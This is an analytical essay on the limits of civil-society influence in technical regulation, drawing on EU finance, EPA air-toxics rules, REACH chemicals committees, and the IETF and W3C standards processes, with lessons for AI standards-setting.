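The EU tried to give consumers a place inside its financial regulators. In 2011 its three supervisors, for banking, securities markets, and insurance and pensions, set up four permanent advisory councils called Stakeholder Groups. Each had 30 members serving terms of two and a half years, and some seats went to consumer bodies and academics. The supervisors had relied on the industry for information about markets, and the groups were supposed to add other views.

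Redert, in *The difficult role of consumer groups in the shaping of financial regulation*, interviewed members of these groups for his doctoral research. He found that the membership was balanced but the discussions were much less so. Members might debate which percentages to use in valuing an insurer's liabilities, for example. Industry representatives dealt with such matters daily and had staff to help them. Consumer representatives prepared by themselves, without extra pay, and needed a lot of time to work out which topics affected consumers. Some members reportedly never spoke during their term.

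One representative, whose organisation had an annual budget of €240,000, recalled sitting beside a man whose association's members managed almost €10 trillion. Another said the industry played professional basketball while consumer groups played something "even lower than street basketball". A third thought the industry used its expertise as part of its lobbying strategy, because it could win arguments on technical grounds.

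According to Kastner's *From Outsiders to Insiders* (2017), the European consumer organisation BEUC complained to the EU Ombudsman in September 2011 that the groups had too few consumer advocates. But adding seats would only partly solve the problem Redert describes, since the new members would face the same technical agenda with the same lack of support.

Redert's findings are preliminary and rest on what members told him. People who feel outmatched may underrate their own effect, and he doesn't compare the groups' advice with the supervisors' final rules. Interviewees on both sides also made positive comments, saying they tried to keep lobbying to a minimum and valued the groups as places to exchange ideas.

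Time is a constraint as well as expertise. BETTER FINANCE, a Brussels federation that represents savers and individual investors, says it was represented in 44 EU advisory groups in 2025 and responded to 24 consultations that year (BETTER FINANCE, 2026). In 2020 it had eight staff. Unless it has grown a lot since, either each employee has to cover five or six groups or experts from its member organisations must do much of the work. A consumer body that wins a seat on every AI committee could soon have the same difficulty.

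### Finance Watch

In June 2010, 22 members of the European Parliament, from five of its seven political groups, signed a petition for a specialist NGO to represent consumers and counter the financial industry's lobbying (Kastner, 2016, *Partners in advocacy for financial reforms*). They were about to vote on a long list of financial laws, and most of the detailed advice they could get came from the companies those laws would regulate. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory later counted seven times as many encounters with EU institutions by the financial industry as by NGOs, trade unions and consumer organisations combined (cited in Kastner, 2016).

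The result was Finance Watch, which registered in Belgium in April 2011. It gained expertise quickly by recruiting people who had worked in the industry, including its first secretary general, Thierry Philipponnat, a former banker. Such recruits may bring the industry's assumptions with them, a possibility researchers have examined more closely among bank supervisors than among campaigners.

Money was harder to find. The European Commission's *Ex-ante evaluation for establishing a Union Programme to support activities* (2016) puts Finance Watch's average annual costs for 2012 to 2014 at €1.9 million, of which EU grants covered up to 60 per cent. Its members paid around €50,000 a year in total, and its only other large, stable donor was the Dutch Adessium Foundation. The Commission expected that Finance Watch would probably close during 2017 without EU money. It argued that nobody else could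 have taken over the work, because only Finance Watch and BETTER FINANCE had applied for the grants.

Parliament then approved a funding programme for 2017 to 2020 by 547 votes to 49, according to Parltrack. The two organisations shared about €6 million, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission gives positive assessment of work of Finance Watch and BETTER FINANCE*. Finance Watch received €2.7 million of this between May 2017 and the end of 2019, or about €1 million a year. It still depended on a few donors, with most of the rest of its funding coming from the MAVA Foundation, a nature charity.

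The official evaluations have been favourable. The European Commission's *Evaluation report of the Union programme to support specific activities* (2020) concluded that the programme had generally met its objectives. Between 2017 and 2019, Finance Watch answered 33 public consultations with about 13 staff, and its seats on official expert groups rose from five to seven. BETTER FINANCE (2025) quotes a more recent Commission evaluation as finding that both organisations had represented consumers effectively, though as a grant recipient it has an incentive to quote favourable passages.

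These evaluations are better evidence of activity than of influence. The Commission was judging its own programme, mainly from the two organisations' documents, 25 interviews and a survey whose respondents included their members. It acknowledged that nobody can attribute a legal text to one organisation's advocacy, but it identified some amendments that the two organisations had proposed and legislators later adopted, for instance in a law on a pan-European pension product.

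The European Commission is Finance Watch's main funder and one of the institutions it lobbies. Since 2016 the Commission has paid for specified activities rather than contributing to the organisation's general budget, so Finance Watch must describe its planned work in some detail before it gets the money. This gives the Commission better control over public spending and more say over Finance Watch's agenda, at least in principle. Sustainable finance was one of Finance Watch's main topics in 2018 and 2019, when the Commission had an action plan on the subject and MAVA was funding a programme on the economics of nature that included Finance Watch. With two dominant funders, it is difficult to know what Finance Watch would have chosen otherwise, though the topic may simply have been important and many of its members would have wanted it covered.

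### What consumer groups won in Brussels

Kastner offers the best evidence on influence. She conducted more than 70 interviews with lobbyists, campaigners and officials between 2011 and 2013, and traced what happened to consumer groups' demands in three EU reforms. Civil society groups had far fewer resources than banks. Finance Watch spent €330,000 on communications, meetings and research in its first 18 months, while Deutsche Bank alone spent about €2 million on EU lobbying in 2012.

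Finance Watch did best on a law about investment products for ordinary customers, which requires sellers to provide a short, plain-language information sheet so that people can compare products before they buy. Finance Watch met the Parliament's negotiators in autumn 2012 and circulated mock-ups of its version of the sheet the following spring. Pervenche Bères, the member who steered the law through Parliament (its rapporteur), included many of Finance Watch's recommendations in her draft report, and other members proposed the rest as amendments. The final law had a warning label for certain products and better disclosure of advisers' fees. It also covered some insurance products that were not in the Commission's original proposal.

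Finance Watch had help from part of the industry. The European fund industry wanted competing products to face the same rules as its own, and British and Dutch insurers supported the law while French and German insurers opposed it. Political scientists use the term "Baptist-bootlegger coalition" for a group with a moral aim and a group with a commercial one that want the same rule. Pension funds lobbied separately for an exemption and won it.

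The second law, on mortgages, was a compromise. Consumer groups won a general ban, which the Commission had not proposed, on forcing borrowers to buy other products along with a loan. They also won a right for borrowers to repay early, though lenders may charge compensation. The industry got rid of a duty to refuse credit in some cases, and one of its representatives told Kastner that it "could live with" the result.

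Consumer groups largely lost the third case, the creation of the financial supervisors. They wanted a separate consumer agency like the American one but got a limited consumer mandate within the three supervisors. Parliament added a power to prohibit certain harmful products, but Britain, France and Germany were reluctant to hand authority to the EU. Kastner concludes that when important member states oppose a proposal, NGO support for reformers in the Commission and Parliament has little or no effect.

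She identifies three conditions for success: the crisis had damaged the industry's standing, consumer groups formed coalitions and used their own expertise, and they had allies among the people drafting and amending the laws. Three cases are too few to separate the effects of these conditions. The supervisors' law passed in September 2010, before Finance Watch existed, and only 12 consumer groups and trade unions answered the consultation on it. The failure could therefore reflect weak organisation as well as government opposition. Finance Watch's success with the information sheet is also hard to credit to expertise alone, because the rapporteur was sympathetic and the industry was divided.

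The rapporteur matters especially for any comparison with AI standards. Finance Watch needed to persuade one politician who could put its wording into the draft and had to answer to voters. JTC 21 has no such person, so a consumer group there would need a national standards body to play a similar role, and standards bodies have less reason to care about public opinion.

The industry's weakness didn't last. In December 2013, officials in the Commission's financial services department were still under temporary instructions not to meet bankers or their lobbyists, but public attention was already declining. Kastner's 2016 note follows the proposed tax on financial transactions, which 81 per cent of people supported in a 2011 EU poll. In 2013 the negotiations moved from open debate to the Commission's working party on indirect taxation, which gave the industry new chances to win exemptions and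 delays. Three years later, the Commission announced that it would cut funding for its own advisory group of financial services users. Finance Watch kept its grants and therefore its experts, but fewer people in Brussels were looking for advice on how to restrain the banks.

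## Chemicals: who holds the data and who meets the regulator first

Finance Watch could learn how an investment product worked by hiring someone who used to sell it. In chemicals, the important facts are often measurements from inside one company's plants, such as how much vapour escapes from a storage tank, and regulators have to get many of them from the companies they regulate. Wendy Wagner, a law professor at the University of Texas, has studied how this affects rulemaking at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Most of the American evidence below comes from her and her co-authors, so it depends heavily on one research programme.

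### How information capture works

Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, starts from US agencies' duty to answer significant comments, which the courts enforce. One court overturned a Food and Drug Administration rule on whitefish partly because the agency had not responded to an important technical point. Appeal courts cap the length of lawyers' briefs, but nothing limits how much a commenter may send an agency, which must accept it all and pay to sort it. Wagner calls this lack of limits "filter failure".

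The rules on lawsuits encourage long comments. In general, a group can challenge a final rule in court only on points that someone raised in specific detail during the comment period, so a company's lawyers have good reason to raise every objection they can think of and attach supporting documents. The agency doesn't know whether it will face judges who defer to its expertise or judges who examine every step, so it prepares for the second kind by writing a long, heavily documented rule. Congress asked agencies for a "concise general statement" of each rule's basis and purpose, but Wagner found no case in which a court had rejected a rule for being too long or too hard to understand.

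All this makes taking part more expensive. Wagner's argument about who drops out can be put as a simple inequality. A group takes part if

$$pB > C,$$

where $p$ is the chance that its comment changes the rule, $B$ is what the change is worth to the group, and $C$ is the cost of reading the documents and writing the comment. Suppose that a good comment costs $200,000. A company that would save $5 million from the change should pay for it if the chance of success is above 4 per cent. An NGO with an annual budget of $1 million would have to spend a fifth of it, and the benefit would go to people who may never hear about the rule. As the issues get narrower, $B$ also falls for the NGO, because it can no longer explain to donors or journalists what is at stake.

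When the NGO leaves, the agency loses the participant most likely to point out which of the industry's objections are weak, and only the industry can still credibly threaten to sue. The staff may concede a series of small points to get the rule finished. This can happen without bribery or any intent by the companies. It differs from cognitive capture because an official can disagree with a company throughout and still give way for lack of time.

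Wagner's example is a 1994 rule on storage tanks at large petrochemical plants. EPA required lids with tight seals on most tanks. To check the seals for wear, it required one visual inspection a year by a company employee, rather than electronic monitors or regular tests with a gas detector. A company that finds a fault has 45 days to repair it and can give itself two 30-day extensions, so a seal that fails the day after an inspection could leak for more than 15 months without the company breaking the rule.

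Twenty-two companies and industry associations, two public-interest groups and four state bodies commented on the tank section. The full rule involved more than 100 contested issues and, with its preamble, ran to over 195,000 words, or about 16 hours of reading at 200 words a minute. EPA did not explain in the rule why the inspections were so infrequent. Wagner suspects that the few groups opposing industry couldn't keep up with every issue, and that EPA, facing a legal deadline, may have traded this point for others. She has no direct evidence for either. Inspecting a simple seal once a year might even have been reasonable, though in that case EPA could easily have said so.

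### Ninety air-toxics rules

Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, looked for this kind of imbalance in 90 rules that EPA issued between 1994 and 2009, nearly all of its rules limiting toxic air pollution from large industrial sources. The law requires EPA to base each limit on the cleanest plants in an industry, so it has to know what those plants emit and how their equipment works. The researchers chose EPA partly because it has a reputation for resisting ordinary capture, so if industry dominated even there, the cause was more likely to be the process than the staff.

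Law students used EPA's records to count its contacts with outside groups. Before EPA published a proposal, industry had an average of 84 informal contacts with the agency per rule, including letters, calls and meetings, while public-interest groups had 0.7. (The article also gives a ratio of at least 170 to 1, but its averages give 120 to 1.) Another 86 communications per rule came from EPA's formal requests for information. State regulators had nine contacts.

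EPA spent about four years on each proposal. It had a legal reason to settle as much as possible in that time, because a final rule that differs too much from the proposal can require a second round of comments. Agencies generally don't have to record meetings held before a proposal. One corporate official described spending nine months on a 300-page draft regulation with technical data. The company gave it to EPA before the agency had really started work, and he said it had "a tremendous impact".

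There is a good argument for these early contacts. An EPA official quoted in the study said that without industry's help the agency would be relying on textbooks and writing "rules that are ridiculous". But an NGO may not learn that work has begun, because EPA doesn't send it requests for data.

After EPA published a proposal, industry sent about 81 per cent of the comments, or 35 per rule, while public-interest groups sent about 4 per cent, or 2.4 per rule. Public-interest groups did not comment on 52 per cent of the rules, and 19 per cent of the comments they did send were late, twice industry's rate.

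To see what changed, the students read EPA's account of the significant comments on each rule. EPA made about 13 significant changes per rule, and 83 per cent of them weakened the rule. It rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one. Rules with more industry comments also tended to have more weakening changes (correlation of 0.56).

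These results are less certain than the contact counts. The students often disagreed about how to classify a change. For changes that favoured public-interest groups, their agreement score was only 0.36, against the researchers' benchmark of 0.75. The method also counts a minor clarification and a major exemption as one change each, and assumes that every weakening request came from industry. EPA may have proposed strict rules because it expected to weaken them later. Removing a requirement is also legally safer than adding one, since fewer people can complain that the change took them by surprise.

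The study also does not directly test Wagner's theory that volume drives NGOs away, because all 90 rules were technical and there are no simple rules to compare them with. A shortage of money would produce much the same figures.

### Where the public-interest groups were

The groups had also chosen to focus on making EPA issue rules. EPA issued 66 of the 90 rules under court-ordered deadlines, and the researchers believe that public-interest groups brought most or all of the lawsuits behind them. Such suits are cheap to bring because the court decides only whether the law sets a deadline and whether EPA missed it. Before Congress amended the law in 1990, toxic air pollution from large plants was effectively unregulated, so almost any rule was better than none. A group with one lawyer and no engineer could reasonably decide to sue for rules and leave the technical arguments to others.

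The drawback of this strategy is that a rushed agency depends even more on the people who already have the data. An AI advocacy group that campaigned for a tight deadline on safety standards but had nobody to work on their content could run into the same problem.

Publicity didn't make up for the lack of staff. Major newspapers covered only 12 of the 90 rules, in 32 articles over 19 years. Public-interest groups sent an average of almost ten comments on each rule that got coverage and 1.35 on each of the others. Most of the articles appeared after the comment period had closed, so the coverage can't have prompted most of those comments.

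The courts gave public-interest groups limited help. Wagner found in *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings* that judges reviewed only 8 per cent of the 90 rules. Public-interest groups won nearly all of their cases, but EPA mostly ignored the rulings or read them narrowly, and had not replaced most of the rules the courts struck down. Wagner suggests that the threat of a long lawsuit may help industry more than actual lawsuits help the public.

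Groups can also lose ground after a rule is final. About 70 per cent of the air-toxics rules went through at least one revision, usually without a new comment period. Wagner and colleagues describe an earlier case, a rule on wood preservatives, in which 267 individuals and groups commented but only three went to court. Greenpeace and the Environmental Defense Fund had won points during the comment period but stayed out of the litigation, and the litigation undercut those gains.

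### When industry dominates and still loses

A later study, *Deliberative Rulemaking* (Wagner, West and colleagues, 2021), complicates this account. It followed 125 rules in three programmes: EPA's chemical testing rules, workplace safety rules, and the Federal Communications Commission's (FCC) broadcasting rules.

The 38 chemical test rules are the closest match to AI evaluation standards, since they specified which toxicity tests manufacturers had to run. They were technical, cost industry less than $10 million each and got almost no press coverage. Industry sent over 89 per cent of the comments, and public-interest groups took no part in 31 of the 38 rules at any stage. Even so, EPA rejected industry's suggestions about twice as often as it accepted them, so its staff can evidently refuse industry requests even when no one else opposes them.

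How reassuring this is depends on what happened before the proposal. On average, a test rule had 28 recorded contacts before the proposal, eight formal comments, and 15 more contacts between the comment period and the final rule. In the three rules the researchers examined closely, EPA either relied on industry to draft the proposal or negotiated it with companies in advance. The suggestions it later rejected may have been ones it had already turned down in private. The researchers could see how a rule changed after it was proposed, but not before, because they had no earlier version.

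The main public-interest group in this field, the Natural Resources Defense Council, effectively accepted the negotiations. A federal court also accepted them, provided that EPA then published the result for comment. An EPA employee told the researchers that companies knew far more about the toxicity of their chemicals than the agency's toxicologists did, because the companies had developed them.

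Workplace safety rules had the opposite problem. Well-organised groups took part so extensively that the researchers call the outcome paralysis. So more equal participation can leave workers without a rule for years. The researchers thought other agencies could adopt some features of the FCC's approach, which proceeds in smaller steps.

### Making companies supply the data

Under the law in force during the study, EPA could order tests of a chemical only after showing that companies made it in large quantities or that it might pose a significant risk. REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, took effect in 2007 and requires companies to provide evidence first. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must generally register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) and supply safety data before selling it. Larger tonnages require more data, and from 10 tonnes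 the company must also assess the risks and explain how users can control them.

Chemical registration data helps NGOs as well as regulators. ECHA publishes much of it, so a toxicologist at an NGO can search for worrying results in studies that the manufacturers paid for. If AI developers had a similar duty to publish safety tests before releasing a model, many NGOs would not have to pay for the $151,000 evaluation described earlier.

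Under REACH, companies pay to produce the evidence on their chemicals, but others must pay to check it, and NGOs would still need an expert to do so. Companies choose the laboratories and summarise the results, and a study's funding can influence its conclusions. ECHA checks only a portion of the registrations in depth. An NGO that suspects a poor study can point out its flaws, but it usually can't afford to repeat it.

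### Seven seats each

REACH also gives outsiders a place in the room. ECHA's Member State Committee consists of experts appointed by national governments. It settles disagreements about which further tests a company must run, and it identifies "substances of very high concern". Observers may attend, but they have no vote. ECHA's *Registered Accredited Stakeholder Organisations Regarded as Fulfilling the Eligibility Criteria* (2023) sets the number of observer seats at 14, half the number of committee members, and divides them equally between industry and civil society. In October 2023 the seats were filled as follows:

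| Quota | Seats | Seats in use | Organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 7 | 6 | Seven trade bodies, two of which share a seat |
| Environment and health | 4 | 4 | ChemSec, ClientEarth, the European Environmental Bureau, Greenpeace and the Health and Environmental Alliance, in rotation |
| Animal welfare | 2 | 2 | Five groups, in rotation |
| Trade unions | 1 | 1 | The European Trade Union Confederation |

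Civil society was using all seven of its seats, and industry was using all but one of its own. That is very different from 84 contacts against 0.7, but the figures measure different things. The European list covers only attendance at one committee's meetings, not any letters or calls its members received in between.

The groups holding the seven civil society seats don't form a single bloc. Much toxicity data comes from animal experiments, so the animal welfare groups may oppose a test that the environmental groups want. The animal welfare groups could then be on the same side as the company that would have to pay for the test.

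ECHA's engagement policy (2011) also requires observers' contributions to be scientific or technical, and forbids observers to use meetings "to promote political objectives or for lobbying". An observer can argue in a meeting that a study ended too early to detect cancer, but not that nobody should have to bear the risk for the sake of a cheaper paint. The restriction applies equally to industry, and it probably makes officials more willing to have observers. But companies can usually express their interests as technical objections, whereas an NGO's main concern may be political. The NGO in the chatbot example could use such a seat to argue about sample size, but would have trouble arguing that 2 per cent is too many harmful answers.

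The other conditions favour organisations with steady staffing. Each group should preferably send the same person each time, who needs the chair's agreement to bring an expert for a specific item. Observers sign declarations of interest and confidentiality, and the committee can hold all or part of a meeting in private. ECHA's committees may stop inviting a group that rarely attends. Groups can cut the cost of attendance by sharing a seat, but a group that misses meetings will find it harder to follow a long case.

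### ChemSec's list

One of the groups that share those seats, the Swedish NGO ChemSec, also uses the law's technical criteria from outside. In 2008 it launched its SIN List ("Substitute It Now"). REACH defines substances of very high concern as those that cause cancer, genetic mutations or reproductive harm, those that persist and accumulate in the environment, and others of equivalent concern, such as some that disrupt hormones. ChemSec applied these criteria to published data and listed the substances it believed met them. It could do this without a laboratory because others had already done the tests, but it needed toxicologists who could interpret the results.

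The first SIN List had 267 substances. The official equivalent, ECHA's candidate list, started a few weeks later with 15. By late 2025 the candidate list had about 250 entries, while the SIN List had more than 1,000 substances. The gap is smaller than it looks because one entry on the candidate list can cover a group of related chemicals.

A company that sells a product containing a substance on the candidate list may have to tell its customers, and may later need permission to use the substance. It can ignore the SIN List, although some companies use that list to predict which chemicals regulators will restrict next and look for substitutes early. Before a substance goes on the candidate list, a national authority or ECHA has to prepare a case, and the Member State Committee has to agree on it unanimously or pass it to the Commission. ChemSec can add a substance to the SIN List as soon as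 its own experts are satisfied.

ChemSec's influence on the official list is hard to judge because both lists use the same criteria, so substances on its list would move to the official one even if nobody at ECHA had read it. Its clearer achievement is a cheap method for applying those criteria. An NGO could do the same for AI if the law set specific criteria for a dangerous model and required developers to publish the test results needed to apply them.

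The data available under REACH may change. The Commission planned to propose a revision by the end of 2025, and its ideas included limiting registrations to ten years and collecting data on polymers, which are currently exempt from registration. Either change would give groups like ChemSec more or newer data to check. In September 2025 the Commission's internal Regulatory Scrutiny Board gave the plan's impact assessment a negative opinion, and the Commission missed its target date. In July 2025 the Commission also proposed a separate founding law for ECHA, which gives NGOs and companies a chance to seek changes in how the agency works with outsiders.

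## Telecoms and internet standards: influence through committee work

ECHA's observers can speak but can't vote or lobby. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the standards computers use to exchange data over the internet, has no such rules. It holds no votes, and anyone may join a discussion or propose a text. If formal exclusion is civil society's main problem, it should do well at the IETF. Human-rights advocates have been trying to influence the IETF's standards since 2014, and the anthropologist Corinne Cath-Speth, who also publishes as Corinne Cath, worked alongside them while studying their efforts for her doctorate.

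### Getting into the room

An IETF standard starts as an Internet-Draft, which anyone may submit, according to *HTTP Cookies*, an account of the IETF's dispute over privacy and browser cookies. A working group usually discusses the draft, mostly by email, until its chairs judge that there is "rough consensus". The senior engineers who steer the IETF then ask the whole organisation for final comments. If they approve the draft, the IETF publishes it as a numbered document called a Request for Comments (RFC), which companies can choose whether to follow.

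The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) and 3GPP are harder to join.

| Body | Subject | Who can take part | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IETF | How data travels over the internet | Any individual | No membership fee, but travel to three meetings a year |
| W3C | Web pages and browsers | Member organisations, plus experts whom a group's chair invites | Annual dues that vary with an organisation's size, type and location |
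| 3GPP | Mobile networks, such as 5G | Organisations that belong to one of its regional partner bodies, such as ETSI in Europe | The partner body's dues, plus travel to frequent meetings |

An NGO that wanted to argue about location tracking in 5G would have to join a partner body before it could speak at 3GPP. If the members can't agree, they can vote, and a proposal needs 71 per cent to pass. Each member organisation has one vote, but a large company can have several because its subsidiaries may join separately. Speakers at a 2025 forum named membership fees, technical language and closed meetings as barriers at standards bodies generally, according to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #34 How Do Technical Standards Shape Connectivity and Inclusion*.

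The IETF charges no fees, but travel to its meetings can still be a barrier. The meetings rotate between Europe, North America and Asia, and an advocate from South-East Asia told Cath-Speth (2021), in *Changing Minds and Machines*, that each one required a visa application a month ahead and a week of paperwork. An engineer with a European passport and a corporate travel budget would hardly notice these obstacles.

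### How influence builds up

The IETF's unofficial motto rejects "kings, presidents and voting" in favour of "rough consensus and running code", or working software. A standard is useless unless someone builds it into a product, so people whose employers will do so have an advantage. The IETF's chair said in 2025 that people take part as individuals, whatever organisation they belong to (summarised in Digital Watch's *Networking Session #138 IAB Tech & Policy*, 2025). But engineers told Cath-Speth that a remark carries more weight if the speaker's company runs a large share of internet traffic. One participant saw no point in working on a standard that the biggest companies didn't plan to adopt. Another, who had attended since the early 1990s, thought the largest companies could often settle a question among themselves without the IETF.

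Influence also takes a lot of time. *The WebStand Project* (2010) analysed 20,697 emails that about 2,900 people sent to W3C lists from 2002 to 2006. They averaged seven each, but the most active person wrote 1,077, about 5 per cent of the total. Universities and public research institutions could not field many active participants. The number of emails is a poor measure of influence, since someone with little influence can also write a thousand, but someone who writes seven in four years is unlikely to shape a standard.

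Regular attendance builds trust between people who might need favours. One of Cath-Speth's interviewees described engineers from rival network companies who drink together at meetings and can later phone each other when traffic fails, even though their bosses would object. Engineers often try out new proposals at informal sessions with free drinks. A woman working on human rights said she felt out of place, perhaps unsafe, in a room with hundreds of men and a handful of women. Advocates who skip these sessions miss much of the discussion, and an NGO that sends a new person every year has to build trust again each time.

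Drafting a document gives a participant less power at the IETF than it might elsewhere. In *The Technology We Choose to Create*, Cath explains that drafters usually record what others agree. She kept that role on the advocates' main document because it let her follow the debate closely and receive private as well as public comments. Drafting is therefore useful to advocates because they learn the objections, even if they can't overrule them.

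Many engineers want participation to be hard. One told Cath-Speth that the IETF doesn't have the resources to explain to the entire planet why each idea is bad, so newcomers should have to make some effort. Requiring effort is a reasonable answer to the problem Wagner calls filter failure. The EPA has to accept every page that commenters send, whereas the IETF makes outsiders prove themselves first, often in harsh arguments. But both systems favour participants with money and time.

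### ARTICLE 19 trains advocates

ARTICLE 19, a freedom-of-expression organisation based in London, has taken part in internet standards bodies since 2014 and runs a fellowship to bring others into them. According to its *Call for Applications* (2024), fellows work an average of eight hours a week for 12 months and receive $500 a month. ARTICLE 19 assigns each fellow a mentor and pays for three standards or policy meetings. It recommends knowledge of networking but doesn't require it.

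The fellowship pays about $14 an hour for 416 hours of work a year. An engineer whose company pays for full-time standards work has more than four times as many hours a year, and probably does the work for many years. ARTICLE 19 seems aware of this gap, since it requires applicants to explain how they will keep taking part after the fellowship.

Fellows can also work at bodies other than the IETF, including 3GPP and the European organisations that write the AI Act's standards, though applicants for the latter must say how they will get onto a national delegation or committee. In 2019, ARTICLE 19's *Call for Applications* offered a track on radio standards, including 3GPP's, to uncover how low-level technical choices affect human rights. The past projects in the 2024 call were at the IETF, the engineering association IEEE, the internet address body ICANN and the telecoms body ITU, but none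 were at 3GPP.

### The research group and RFC 8280

The idea for the Human Rights Protocol Considerations group came up at a boat party on the Bosphorus in 2014, according to the civil society network APC. Its founders were Joana Varon, a lawyer who ran a digital rights organisation in Brazil; Niels ten Oever of ARTICLE 19; and Avri Doria, an engineer with long experience of the IETF. They set it up in the Internet Research Task Force (IRTF), the IETF's research arm, which does not write standards.

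A US government grant to one founder's employer funded the start of the group's work. The grant was for work on freedom of expression and access to information, which influenced the group's agenda. Engineers from industry then objected that the group was cherry-picking rights, so the advocates widened their work to cover the whole Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Cath estimates that about 75 people were active between 2014 and 2017, roughly a third each from industry, NGOs and universities.

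After three years of discussion, the group published RFC 8280, *Research into Human Rights Protocol Considerations* (ten Oever and Cath, 2017). The document is informational, so engineers have no duty to follow it. It lists questions for them to ask about a new protocol (a set of rules for exchanging data), such as whether users can tell when somebody has restricted their access to a page. The advocates hoped that every future RFC would include a section answering these questions.

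### What changed in the protocols

The advocates' clearest success came in 2018 and concerned WebRTC, a protocol for voice and video calls in web browsers. It sometimes revealed a user's private IP address, which can help identify a device and its user. Engineers had known about this for some time, but the advocates pointed out the danger it could pose to a whistle-blower or a dissident in a repressive state. Cath-Speth considers them instrumental in devising updates that partly fixed the problem, though she warns against assuming that such technical fixes protect human rights immediately.

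RFC 8280 itself had little effect, and by 2020 hardly anyone outside the group had used it. The first RFC with a human-rights section was RFC 8492, on password security, in 2019. The section asserts a right to "keep and bear arms", which is in the US constitution but not in the Universal Declaration, and describes the protocol as a weapon for self-defence.

Nine of the more serious engineers tested the guidelines on their own work and found the exercise interesting, but argued that most of the human-rights problems arose later, when companies deployed a protocol. Others said that rights sometimes conflict and that choosing between them is a job for courts or politicians. Many feared that governments would use human rights as a reason to take over the IETF's work.

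The engineers' strongest point is about deployment, and the WebRTC case partly supports it. A protocol's designers can't stop a government from tapping a network, but they can decide whether a browser reveals a user's IP address by default. The engineers also already cared about privacy. The IETF had published RFC 7258, which treats mass surveillance as an attack on the internet, in 2014. The advocates did best when they gave engineers a new reason to act on a commitment they already held, and made little headway when they asked them to take on a new one.

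### Did the advocates come to think like engineers?

The advocates described human rights in engineering terms to get a hearing. One told an engineer that considering them was a "values trade-off", like weighing speed against security. The group modelled RFC 8280 on the IETF's existing privacy guidelines and followed stricter procedures than the IRTF required. But the privacy guidelines are optional, so the human-rights guidelines looked optional too. The group was in what one advocate called "a classic Catch-22". It needed the engineers' language to be heard, but using that language turned its demands into one more design consideration.

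According to Cath, the internet governance scholars Milton Mueller and Farzaneh Badiei think the advocates oversimplified the link between technology and society by expecting protocols to deliver rights, and that their efforts were futile. She replies that the advocates failed because of the IETF's culture. Its engineers believe they should not prescribe how anyone uses their technology, so they saw requests to consider human rights as attempts to control the network. Cath thinks advocates could still succeed and wants more research on how.

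The advocates judged their strategy more harshly. One told Cath-Speth that playing by the book "got us nowhere", and that considering human rights wasn't in the engineers' nature. Someone who had absorbed the engineers' assumptions would probably have agreed that rights were outside the IETF's remit. The advocates also kept insisting that the purpose of the internet was to connect people, while engineers talked about connecting machines. *Off the Beaten Path*, Cath-Speth and ten Oever's report on a 2019 workshop, begins with Amnesty International's attack on the business model of the big technology companies, an unlikely way for an engineer to open a discussion of protocols.

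This looks more like a tactic than cognitive capture, although the tactic had some of the same effects. Cath-Speth co-wrote RFC 8280 and ten Oever is her former boss, which weakens the evidence, but she is very critical of the RFC. Her study can't show whether a more combative approach would have worked better, because nobody tried one at the IETF.

In 2024 the group published RFC 9620, *Guidelines for Human Rights Protocol and Architecture Considerations*, an update by Grover and ten Oever that is again informational. The group met for an hour in Vienna in July 2026, with Cath among the speakers, according to the agenda in IRTF's *Human Rights Protocol Considerations (hrpc) RG* (2026). At that meeting the UN human rights office said that standards bodies and the human-rights community were each short of the other's expertise (OHCHR's *Technical Standards and Human Rights* (2026)), which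 is much the same problem the founders set out to solve in 2014.

Other organisations rate the guidelines more highly than IETF engineers have. A paper for a January 2026 meeting of the ITU, the UN's telecoms agency, lists RFC 9620 among practices that build rights into protocol design. It also reports that ETSI is considering a pilot of "lightweight human-rights checkpoints" in its standards work. Such a checkpoint could matter more than another guideline if a committee had to pass it before publishing a standard. Funding may be harder to find than in 2014, since the US programme that funds internet-freedom groups has reportedly been "effectively gutted" (Down, 2026, *US funding for global internet freedom 'effectively gutted'*).

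### Copy protection in the browser

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, took the combative approach at the W3C. It had lawyers, programmers and a paid membership, so it had most of what the advocates at the IETF lacked.

In 2013 W3C began work on Encrypted Media Extensions, a standard way for browsers to play video with copy protection (digital rights management, or DRM). Film companies and Netflix wanted it, and Techdirt's *EFF Resigns From W3C After DRM In HTML Is Approved* (2017) argues that W3C treated the matter as settled once they did. EFF objected partly because Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets companies sue people who bypass copy protection, even if they have a legitimate reason. Security researchers looking for flaws in the browser's video software and people adding features for blind viewers could both be at risk.

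When its formal objection failed, EFF offered to drop its opposition if W3C's members promised not to sue anyone under such laws unless they also had another legal claim, such as copyright infringement. A film company could still have sued a pirate but not a researcher who copied nothing. W3C already had policies on its members' intellectual property, and EFF wanted to extend them. W3C's leadership refused and proposed a discussion group instead, with no binding powers and a report due long after the standard was likely to be finished.

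The Ethereum Foundation (2017), which supports a blockchain network and has plenty of skilled programmers, also filed a formal objection in April 2017. In July Tim Berners-Lee, W3C's director and the inventor of the web, overruled all the objections. EFF appealed, arguing that W3C had never put the compromise to its members. The appeal, the first in W3C's history, led to a vote in which 58.4 per cent backed publication, according to a post by EFF's representative Cory Doctorow quoted in *EFF Resigns From W3C* (2017). W3C published the standard in September, and EFF resigned the same day.

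W3C had a serious case for standardising the extensions. Browsers had relied on plug-ins to play protected video, and Berners-Lee argued that people who were going to watch it anyway were safer doing so in a browser than in a downloaded app (MacSurfer's *EFF resigns from W3C in wake of EME DRM standardisation*). The main browsers had built in the extensions before the vote, so rejecting the standard would not have removed them. W3C's leaders also doubted that the companies would accept any compromise, but they never asked the members to vote on one, so nobody knows whether they were right.

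EFF seems to have lost because it had nothing the companies needed, not because it lacked expertise. Netflix could threaten to keep its films out of the browser, while EFF could only threaten to leave W3C. EFF's compromise was specific and left companies free to enforce their copyrights. EFF also says that many members' representatives privately told its campaigners that the standard was a terrible idea. If that is true, EFF had persuaded many of the engineers, but at W3C their employers hold the votes.

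Most of the detailed evidence comes from EFF, which had reason to portray the result as money prevailing over technical judgement. Its lawyers and engineers may also have helped other members see problems they would have missed, which vote counts don't show. But EFF's four years of skilled work inside the organisation won no binding protection for anyone on the question that mattered most to it.

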